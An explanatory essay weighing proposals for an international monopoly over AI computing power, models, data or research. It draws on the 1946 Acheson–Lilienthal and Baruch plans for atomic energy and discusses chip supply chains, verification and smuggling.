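# International Monopolies over AI Computing Power, Models, Data and Research

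## Four resources an international body could control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build these models. Some researchers consider this race so dangerous that governments should end it by creating an international monopoly, in which one international body has sole control of a resource every developer needs. The four candidates are computing power, the frontier models themselves, their training data, and the research that improves future models.

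As of October 2026, no international body controls any of the four resources. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compared what international institutions might do about AI with what existing ones were doing. It listed no existing body that developed frontier AI, and the only existing controls on inputs it listed were semiconductor export controls, which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands run as individual states. Ownership has stayed national since. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that no multilateral institution has made substantial progress on governing AI. The United Nations has a different priority from controlling these resources. According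 to *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, a critical commentary from Tech Policy Press, its main concern is how more countries can take part in the AI economy while managing the risks.

### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build an AI model in stages. They first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful content. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. When the model makes a mistake on an example, the training method adjusts the weights to improve its performance, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens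 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on narrower datasets and reward good answers until it passes their tests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer stores like any other file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, a process called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of chips as a point of control, estimates that one running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these open-weight models afterwards. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

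Compute is the field's word for computing power. Developers measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic steps, and the total depends on how many weights the model has, how much data it is trained on and how many times that data is repeated. Researchers have found fairly regular scaling laws, in which a model's error on its training task falls along a power law as model size, data and compute grow. The laws are much less reliable for predicting whether a model can do a particular job. Developers acted on this pattern, and the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years. The regularity is also why many proposals rely on a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run needs permission or is illegal.

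Research produces better methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency, so a given capability takes less compute. The inventors of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most current models, had roughly the same data and compute as everyone else but got more out of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used. A monopoly that monitored only for enormous training runs would miss some of these gains.

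Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable students with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation alone cannot surpass the most advanced models, because it depends on having a teacher, but it lets others follow them closely even when the teacher's weights stay secret.

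### What outsiders would lose

The simplest way to tell the four monopolies apart is to ask what the body takes away from everyone else.

| Monopoly over | Outsiders lose | Outsiders may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | AI chips in any large quantity | Methods, data, and whatever computing the body rents or lends them |
| Frontier models | The right to build or hold a model above a set level | Chips for other work, weaker models, perhaps paid use of the body's model |
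| Training data | The datasets that a frontier model needs | Chips, methods and less valuable data |
| Frontier research | The right to do the experiments that advance the frontier, and to know the results | Published methods, and research on less capable systems |

Classifying proposals by what others would lose separates a proposal's aim from its means of enforcement. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), for instance, proposes a single facility with the sole right to train models above a compute threshold. Enforcing that right means measuring compute, but firms would keep their chips for smaller runs, so the monopoly is over models rather than compute. The monopoly also covers research, since nobody else could study systems beyond a defined capability.

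A monopoly needs to control only one indispensable input, not the whole production process. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that outsiders could still write code and analyse data, as long as nobody could create transformative AI (AI that changes a whole area of society quickly and irreversibly) without going through the monopoly.

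### Right, possession and lead

Writers on the subject use "monopoly" for three different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One resource is an exclusive legal right. For example, a treaty could allow only the body to train frontier models, while firms and states still owned machines capable of training them. The monopoly's effectiveness would then depend on how well the body could detect and stop breaches.

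Exclusive physical possession is stronger, because if only the body has chips, a violator must first make, buy or steal some. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for the international control of atomic energy, aimed at this kind of possession by giving an international authority control of uranium and thorium from the mines onward.

The body may also be so far ahead that nobody tries to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if major actors such as the United States and the EU pooled their resources, even other great powers might give up hope of catching up, so little inspection would be needed to enforce the arrangement. They distinguish this from hegemony, in which one actor gains the same lead without an international agreement on how it behaves.

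Their definition of an international monopoly covers all three, since it requires only that a single actor keep exclusive control of a dangerous technology and deter others from entering, intentionally or not. That seems too loose for judging proposals. A better test is whether an outsider can get the resource, lawfully and in practice, without the body's consent. The outsider cannot get it lawfully if a treaty reserves it to the body, or in practice if the body possesses all of it. A mere lead is not a monopoly by this test, because competitors remain free to try to get the resource. But a lead can have the same effect as a monopoly while it lasts, so it is also worth studying.

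### Arrangements that resemble a monopoly

A ban applies to everyone without exception. Under licensing, firms or states keep the resource, but an authority decides which of them may use it and for what. Licensing becomes a monopoly if the authority licenses only itself, and a ban if it licenses no one. Under verified limits, states and firms keep their chips and models but accept a cap and let inspectors check compliance.

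A non-proliferation regime lets those who already have a technology keep it and stops others from getting it, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does for nuclear weapons. Verified limits would have to bind both groups. People often confuse the two approaches because they associate both with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Emery-Xu and colleagues object that the IAEA treats nuclear-armed states differently from everyone else, and that great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as those they expect of smaller states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) also treats an inspection agency, a non-proliferation treaty and an American-led allied development project as separate institutions.

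Of the related ideas, a shared laboratory is the hardest to distinguish from an international monopoly. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, pools money and talent from many countries, but its members claim no right to stop others from building accelerators. Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless list "CERN for AI" as a proposal for an international monopoly, which fits only some versions of the idea. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals, makes a more useful distinction. Most joint research schemes would only pool effort, but a few would also exclude all other actors and so create "a de facto or an explicit international monopoly". The review's examples are MAGIC and an earlier suggestion by the researcher Daniel Dewey. By contrast, the computer scientist Philipp Slusallek's "CERN for AI" would let data and knowledge flow freely among collaborators,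 which is close to the opposite of a monopoly.

### Three borderline cases

An international body that owned every large data centre in the world and rented the machines to firms would have a monopoly over computing power. It would not have one over models, data or research, because the firms would choose their own methods and keep the weights they trained. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their version of a monopoly to a national computing pool such as America's National AI Research Resource, except that nobody else may own comparable machines. If the body refused certain training runs, it would also become a licensing authority for models, and if it refused every frontier run except its own, it would have a monopoly over models as well. A finished model runs on a few dozen chips, so a firm that copied out the weights and kept a small cluster elsewhere could use that model without renting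 from the body.

If the body builds the best model in the world but leaves others free to compete, it is a successful shared laboratory rather than a monopoly for as long as they keep trying. If they all give up, the body has a monopoly over frontier models in practice, though any of them may start again if their odds improve. The body can also shrink its own lead by selling access, because customers can train their own models on its model's answers. Even a secure lead may not protect against some dangers. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if fairly modest AI is enough to help someone develop a powerful biological weapon, staying ahead at the frontier does not help, and some form of global verification becomes necessary anyway.

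A treaty that bans all training of frontier models creates no monopoly, because nobody would hold it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, have proposed a halt along these lines. Small changes to such a treaty would create a monopoly. If the parties exempt one international laboratory, that laboratory has a monopoly over frontier models, much like MAGIC. If they hand all the large chip clusters to the treaty's agency for safekeeping, the agency has a monopoly over computing power even if it never trains anything.

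### Five questions to ask of each monopoly

Whether a monopoly would be workable or desirable depends on the resource. Chips are physical objects, while data, methods and weights are information, and this difference affects most of the answers.

1. **Can the body detect the resource in outside hands?** *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* works through one cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling. That is hard to hide, although an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of the building does not show whether the machines are training a model. A stolen dataset or a set of weights on a storage drive has no comparable footprint.

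2. **Can outsiders copy it?** While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, and its owner can disconnect anyone. After someone has published an algorithm or a dataset, removing the original from the web does nothing about the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed.

3. **How long does control last?** Outsiders may learn to make the resource themselves, or to manage with less of it. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, a body that controls only the largest clusters controls less each year. A related measure is breakout time, the time a violator needs, from the start of the violation, to build the forbidden system.

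4. **What useful activity does the world lose?** The chips that train frontier models also serve internet search, translation and speech recognition. Most AI compute goes to running models rather than training them; Amazon's cloud business once put the share at 90% of its workload. A body that took over all AI chips would therefore find itself in charge of a great many services that worry nobody.

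5. **How much power does the holder gain?** A body that owns the chips can cut others off. A body with the only frontier model also has that model's abilities, and might use them. Emery-Xu and colleagues hope that an international monopoly would lack the physical force to dominate states, much as an agency of nuclear scientists would have no missiles. They also warn that the body could usurp power, or that a group of states could capture it and shut out the rest.

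## Why some prefer a monopoly to inspection

Supporters of an international monopoly usually reach it by elimination. They begin with the danger of a race and consider limits that would leave the resource with states and firms. They then decide that inspectors could not enforce those limits, and conclude that one body should hold the resource instead. Written out, the argument has six steps:

1. Rivals who race to build a dangerous technology cut back on safety.
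2. If states and firms keep the essential resource, any limit on the race needs inspection.
3. Inspection fails, because permitted and forbidden uses look alike or because great powers refuse to admit inspectors.
4. If one international body holds the resource, possession by anyone else is itself the violation, and possession is easier to see than misuse.
5. Such a resource exists, and one body can hold it.
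6. The body is less dangerous than the race.

An American board of consultants made much the same argument about atomic energy in 1946, and Emery-Xu and colleagues revived it for AI in 2024. The argument fails if any of its six steps is wrong, though a monopoly might still be worth having for other reasons.

### Racing, and the limits that might slow it

Caution can put a competitor at a disadvantage. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) describes a tradeoff between safety and performance that often arises where speed matters. One of its examples is Facebook, which knowingly used algorithms that promoted anger-provoking content because they best protected its declining market share. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that after ChatGPT's success, Google said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept in developing language models.

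Another of Trager's examples, the Chernobyl reactor, fits less well. Its designers seem to have put efficiency ahead of safety, but the Soviet state had no competitor building reactors on its territory. A sole builder can also neglect safety, which counts against the expectation that a monopoly would be careful.

Racing may also become less dangerous with time. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, an extra warhead was worth little, and they were able to agree to limit how many they deployed. Emery-Xu and colleagues say nobody knows whether AI will follow this pattern. Keeping the technology in a few hands may be enough if developers learn to make their systems safe and gain little from riskier designs. But if developers can still get ahead by taking more risk with each advance, reducing their number only delays an accident.

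Some limits on research don't require inspectors. In 1975, after a temporary moratorium on recombinant DNA research, scientists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on safety rules for it. The rules influenced later standards, but they depended on consensus and professional reputation. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such pressures to be too weak when an invention could make a firm enormously rich or change the balance of power.

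States can also rely on reciprocity, in which each keeps its promise because the others could retaliate if it didn't. That may not work for transformative AI, since one successful violation might leave the other states unable to retaliate. They would need to detect the violation while they could still stop it, which requires some form of inspection.

A non-proliferation regime partly avoids this problem. The great powers keep the technology, so they do not have to inspect each other's laboratories, and tracking goods between countries is less intrusive than checking what a country does at home. Someone who worries mainly about how many countries have advanced AI therefore needs neither a monopoly nor close inspection of the great powers. The argument for a monopoly is meant for people who worry about what the great powers themselves will build.

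### Why the 1946 board rejected inspection alone

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, appointed five consultants to study the control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. The other four were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They began, as most people did, by trying to design an inspection system. Seven weeks later, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, they unanimously rejected any system that relied on inspection alone.

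The main technical difficulty was that a country making atomic power and a country making atomic bombs would do mostly the same things. Both would mine uranium, and both could make plutonium in reactors. Inspectors at a reactor would have to find out what its owners meant to do with the plutonium, which no instrument can measure.

Inspection would also take many people. The board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. They would have to check individuals as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, technologists and probably students were working. The board doubted that able people would want a job that offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a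 principle they had never heard of.

Barnard and colleagues' main objection to inspection is political. Every inspection would cast doubt on a government's good faith in front of its own citizens. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat.

Much of this also applies to AI, where the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that cyber weapons depend almost entirely on secrecy, so they lose most of their value if a government lets inspectors list them. Older weapons do not have this problem, since explosives are just as powerful after inspectors count them.

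New methods of verification may weaken this step. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that cryptography might let inspectors confirm compliance without learning a state's other secrets. But adversaries would have to trust the equipment, and the openness needed to earn their trust would also help anyone who wanted to tamper with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), from a research group at Oxford, addresses a version of this problem: how to identify what goes into and out of a group of AI chips when there is no processor that both sides trust. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers, doubts that a deal has to wait for futuristic technology and proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies.

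If either approach works, inspectors will be better at telling permitted uses from forbidden ones. Neither would help if a great power refused to let the equipment or the auditors in. Anyone arguing for a monopoly today should therefore say which of these two failures of inspection their argument rests on, because technical progress can fix only one.

### Making possession the violation

The board proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the plants that separated uranium-235 and the reactors that made plutonium, and it would do the research on atomic explosives. Nobody else could lawfully mine uranium for any purpose. If someone did, opening the mine would itself be a danger signal, and other countries would not need to wait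 to see how the ore was used.

Suppose a country has 100 large data centres and secretly trains a forbidden model in one of them. Under verified limits, inspectors learn almost nothing from finding a data centre, because 99 of them are used lawfully, so they must check what happens inside each one. If an international body owns all the lawful data centres, inspectors need only compare the ones they find with the body's list.

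The board wanted the Authority to own only the dangerous nuclear activities, meaning those that solved one of the main problems of making a bomb. Countries could carry on safe activities under licence. Medical and scientific use of radioactive tracers was clearly safe. So were small research reactors and some power reactors, provided they ran on "denatured" fuel, which contained an added substance that made it unsuitable for bombs until someone removed it. The board expected the Authority's own plants to produce about half of all atomic power, with the rest open to others.

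This line was less firm than it looked. The board admitted that a country with enough skill and effort could remove the added substance. The State Department acknowledged in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press statement issued that April, that public discussion had raised questions about denaturing. It said that General Leslie Groves had called together Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety denaturing provided. The board had expected the line to move and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it.

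The plan still included some inspection. The Authority would survey the world for uranium and needed a right of access to any region, including a right to return when geologists learned something new. The board suggested that the Authority might take evidence about suspicious sites elsewhere to an international court, which could ask the country concerned to open the site. Barnard and colleagues hoped that control of raw materials would make other large-scale inspection unnecessary. They also thought that a secret programme from mine to bomb would be too big to hide.

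An AI monopoly would face a harder search than a uranium authority, which could start at the mine. Firms and governments already own a great many AI chips, and the monopoly would have to find those as well as watch new production. Tracking chips from the factory would miss any that left before tracking began.

The benefit also depends on the body possessing the chips. If it has only an exclusive right to train frontier models, as under MAGIC, inspectors still have to find out how firms use their own machines, and the fourth step of the argument helps very little.

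Even where it helps to make possession itself the violation, this supports a ban as much as a monopoly. A treaty that barred everyone, including international bodies, from owning a cluster above a certain size would have the same effect. The 1946 board considered forbidding atomic energy altogether and gave two main reasons for preferring an authority. People would want the benefits, such as power and medical research, and an agency that developed the technology would attract better staff and understand new dangers sooner. A similar case for an AI monopoly has to show that the world needs what the monopoly would build.

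### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

*The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the bomb, credits Oppenheimer with most of the report, which developed into the official American proposal. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented that proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946.

Baruch kept the international authority but put far more emphasis on punishment. In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon. He also warned that once the basic information was widely known, a country that seized one of the authority's plants might produce bombs within a year, or much sooner. Punishment therefore had to be quick, but under the United Nations Charter any of the five great powers could veto it in the Security Council. "There must be no veto to protect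 those who violate their solemn agreements", he said, in a passage that Evatt cabled to the Australian government (*312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported warm applause for the speech, but much private criticism from delegates who thought the veto clause "unrealistic".

The order of events mattered as much as the punishments. N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy* reported that, under the American plan, adequate controls and a treaty renouncing the bomb would come before terms for ending bomb production. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had already said that the United States need not stop making bombs when the authority began work. Other countries would open their territory to the authority's geologists while the United States still had atomic bombs.

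Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) called for a ban on making or using atomic weapons, and for countries to destroy their existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto over any control system. According to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, Gromyko said the secret of atomic energy could not stay with one country or group of countries indefinitely.

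On December 30, 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved the essentials of the American plan. Nobody voted against it, but the Soviet Union abstained. A press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* shows that the approved text still ruled out any veto that would protect a wilful violator, and said that a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence. The vote led to no treaty. UN Security Council members received the commission's third report in June 1948, according to the record of the *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year.

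Accounts of the failure differ on how close the two sides came to agreement. Trager attributes the failure to Soviet refusal of strict monitoring and sanctions, which suggests that a milder plan might have had a chance. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an introduction to documents from the Soviet side, however, finds that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Washington was also overconfident. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that President Truman insisted the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, although Oppenheimer told him they soon would.

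On either account, the episode is poor evidence that states that refuse inspection will accept a monopoly. The board had turned to ownership because inspection aroused too much suspicion between rivals. But ownership still required states to give foreigners a right of access and to accept an authority that no government could block, and the Soviet Union would not accept those terms.

### The same argument for AI

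Emery-Xu and colleagues think that only four arrangements could govern what states do with advanced AI in their military sectors.

| Arrangement | Who has the most advanced AI | What others must check | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with norms of use | A few powerful states | Whether the technology spreads to other states | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Verified limits | States and firms, below an agreed cap | What each of them does with its computing infrastructure | None that binds major powers in a comparable case |
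| International monopoly | One international body | Whether anyone else has the essential inputs | The 1946 plan, which failed |
| Hegemony | One dominant state or other actor | Nothing, since there is no agreement to enforce | America's brief monopoly of nuclear weapons |

Their doubts about verified limits rest heavily on history. They found no clear example, in arms-control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology without having a substitute for it. Some treaties look like exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons, but the major powers had nuclear weapons, which served the purpose better. It also had no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union broke it flagrantly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where other countries could easily see them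 and where they had little military use. The United States signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles but withdrew when such defences began to look practical.

The pattern is suggestive, but the test is demanding because it discounts a treaty if the weapon was weak, replaceable or easy to watch, which leaves few weapons. An international monopoly does no better on the same test, since its only precedent is a proposal that states never adopted. In Trager's summary, "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful", and a monopoly would limit that power more than a cap would.

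Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that a monopoly needs less intrusive monitoring than a cap. Under a cap, states keep their data centres, so inspectors have to supervise training runs to check that each system is permitted. A monopoly removes the need for this supervision because no state has the machines for such a run. Both arrangements might still require chips to be tracked, but a monopoly needs less monitoring after the chips are delivered. In return, states have to give up the machines altogether, which many governments may find worse than admitting inspectors.

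A simple cap on computing can avoid some of the same inspection work. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that inspectors will have more trouble judging the purpose of a computation than enforcing a rule against all computing above a fixed scale. The 1946 board had also feared endless disputes over purpose. A monopoly should therefore be compared with a cap that sets a clear numerical limit, and its advantage over such a cap is smaller.

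Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verification or monopoly is the most feasible for AI.

### Whether AI has anything like uranium

The 1946 plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits being rare. Thorium could add to the supply of explosive material only if someone already had uranium, so the board included it as insurance against leaks. Barnard and colleagues wrote that their problem would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Uranium and thorium also had few commercial uses at the time, so taking them away from everyone would disrupt very little.

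In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give three reasons why comparing AI with nuclear technology is misleading.

AI has uses across the whole economy, and most have nothing to do with weapons. The board could hand dangerous activities to an authority and leave a large field of safe ones to everyone else. That division is harder with AI because the same systems and machines often serve both safe and dangerous purposes.

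Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no input that a government can reliably keep from others. Advanced chips come closest, because their production depends on a handful of companies. But Horowitz and Kahn say that smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, that Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips.

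Horowitz and Kahn's remaining reason is that AI's value rises gradually with its performance, so a slightly weaker system is still useful to an army or a company. Nuclear weapons are different, because a country with even one old bomb is in a very different position from a country with none. Under a monopoly, a state that hid a small cluster might therefore gain much less than a state that hid a small arsenal, which makes a minor violation easier to tolerate. But there is also no natural point at which having AI becomes dangerous, so the parties to the treaty would have to choose a threshold and defend it as the technology changed. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might give its owner a decisive and lasting advantage, although they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven.

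They criticize a non-proliferation regime rather than a monopoly, and would prefer to govern AI through standards bodies and existing regulators. But the argument about inputs applies more strongly to a monopoly, because a large leak ends the exclusive possession that justified it, while an export cartel that leaks still slows its customers' rivals.

Chips, models, data and research differ too much for a general answer. The fifth step could be true of one but not the others.

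### Deterring rivals with a lead

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a monopoly based on a lead, which would avoid much of the difficulty over possession. It would deter other states by making the race look unwinnable, so threats of punishment would be unnecessary.

The idea depends on economies of scale. Training a frontier model is very expensive, while each use may cost only a few cents, so the developer with the most customers can spread the training cost furthest. The leader's advantage could then grow, because customers would move to the better product, the leader might own specialised data that others could not afford, and its AI might help produce the next improvement. A longer lead would also lengthen breakout time, giving the body more chance to notice a rival and respond, even with imperfect monitoring.

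When Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024, however, competitors could often reproduce an AI achievement within months. Their argument is about a future in which improvements build on one another too quickly for competitors to do this. If that future does not arrive, the body could spend enormous sums and still have several competitors close behind.

Another problem is that AI's value is continuous. A lead discourages other states from trying to come first, but coming second may still be well worth the money. A government that wants better intelligence analysis or logistics has reason to keep building even if it never expects to catch up, and more reason if it distrusts whoever is ahead. China, for example, might see a joint American and European project as hegemony by a bloc, whatever its members called it.

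This version also conflicts with verified limits. A cap holds the leaders back while others catch up, so it could leave many competitors close to a breakthrough, each tempted to cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a drawback of caps and think a natural monopoly might be better for world politics. Their objection depends on the forecast that one project would pull away without a cap.

### Whether the body is safer than the race

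The 1946 board knew that the international authority it proposed would own enough material and equipment to arm a country. It did not expect UN guards to hold a plant against the host country's army, so it wanted to spread mines, stockpiles and plants among nations. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have similar facilities on theirs. The board also wanted to keep stocks of bomb-grade material as small as possible.

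This protection would be weaker for AI. A government that seized a uranium plant would still have to make bombs, which Baruch estimated could take up to a year. A government that seized a large data centre could use the machines as soon as its own staff could run them. If the site also stored the weights of the body's best model, someone could take the body's most valuable asset by copying one file. Proposals for shared keys, or for sites that other powers could easily destroy, are meant to restore the balance by other means.

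Emery-Xu and colleagues defend the monopoly mainly by comparing it with what might happen without one. Advanced AI may end up in very few hands even if governments do nothing, and whoever holds it could rewrite the rules of international order to suit themselves. A body created by consent and bound by rules looks much better compared with that outcome than with a world of many competing developers. The sixth step therefore depends on a forecast about the race as well as on the design of the body. Someone who expects several developers to stay roughly level has less reason to accept the risk of deliberately creating a single holder.

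## Exclusive control of computing power

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to uranium in 1946, so most proposals for international control begin with it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. It is hard to hide, easy to withhold from others, and simple to measure and report, and a handful of companies dominate the main steps in making the chips.

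These advantages mostly apply to large installations. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing from any controls, and they warn that some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need very little computing power. Counting chips also doesn't show how their owners use them.

Exclusive control is also easier because AI chips don't last, whereas plutonium made in 1946 could still be used in a bomb. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts the life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years. A body that controlled the factories would therefore hold most of the useful chips before long, even if it never found all the old ones.

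### Who makes and owns the chips

Researchers often measure the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching 17.1 million. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates where the chips end up.

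Lithography and memory are two of the less familiar steps in the supply chain. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on a chip, and high-bandwidth memory supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

| Stage | Who dominates it | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 60% of installed compute; Google and Amazon supply much of the rest | 2026 | Stanford HAI |
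| Chip manufacture | TSMC of Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip | 2026 | Stanford HAI |
| EUV lithography | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines | 2025 | Scher and colleagues |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two or three companies | 2025 | Scher and colleagues |
| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with 71% between them | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
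| Location of AI compute | The United States, with 72%; China has about 10% | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

Estimates of each country's share of AI computing power depend on what is counted. Epoch AI put China's share at 15% in May 2025, based on a list of known clusters. The newer figure of about 10% covers chips delivered since 2022 and is based on customs records and estimates of Chinese production. Because the methods differ, the two figures don't show that China has fallen behind. Data on China are also poor. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their numbers for China as lower bounds and left the country out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

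China also has its own supply chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, after a pause in Nvidia's official exports. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. A body that controlled only TSMC, ASML and the memory makers would control nearly all new AI chips for now, but it would also give China a strong reason to expand its own supply chain.

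### How a body would take them over

New chips would be the easiest to register, because they come out of a few factories. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, inspectors would follow chips from the factories that make the processors and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to an approved site. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Most current AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

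The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 set a precedent for watching factories this closely. It let inspectors at the gates of former missile plants weigh departing vehicles and sometimes x-ray them. Scher and colleagues admit that chips are harder to inspect, since nobody can tell exactly what a chip does from the outside.

The body would also have to find the chips already in use. Governments could order owners to report them, then check the reports against sales records, electricity use and interviews with people who build data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests using satellite and infrared images, and documents from companies that sell other specialised equipment for data centres. Investigators could also look for implausible accounts of how companies used their computing power, such as a big AI company claiming to have used $1 billion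 worth of compute on weather simulations. These methods might still miss a well-guarded site underwater or in some other unlikely place.

Buying 17.1 million H100-equivalents would cost about $530 billion, based on the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips. The chips might cost less, because old ones have lost value and new ones do more work per dollar, but the buildings and power supplies would cost extra. Governments could also seize the chips. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Since five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, a few large settlements would cover most of it.

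The body could leave large data centres where they are, under new guards, and move only the smaller collections of chips. Having fewer sites would make the chips easier to count, and easier to disable if someone broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could locate the large sites within days or weeks, but consolidating the smaller collections might take longer because it may require building space for them first.

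After that, the body would have to control the supply of replacement chips. The treaty requires approval for every sale of AI chips and a stricter procedure for the machines that make them. The procedure is stricter because a chip lasts a few years, while a factory can supply a country for much longer. The treaty's council could also cap the world's annual output. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

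### How complete the register would be

Public information would be a poor starting point for establishing exclusive control of computing power. In a chart for October 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* lists 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries. The total, about 1.4 million, is less than a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total. The chart leaves out some countries and may be slightly older, but neither would explain most of the difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which uses a wider range of evidence, still puts a significant minority of the world's AI compute under "Other".

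A treaty body could demand sales records that researchers never see, but smugglers can still divert chips after the sale, as they have under the American export controls on China. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 added a licence requirement for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

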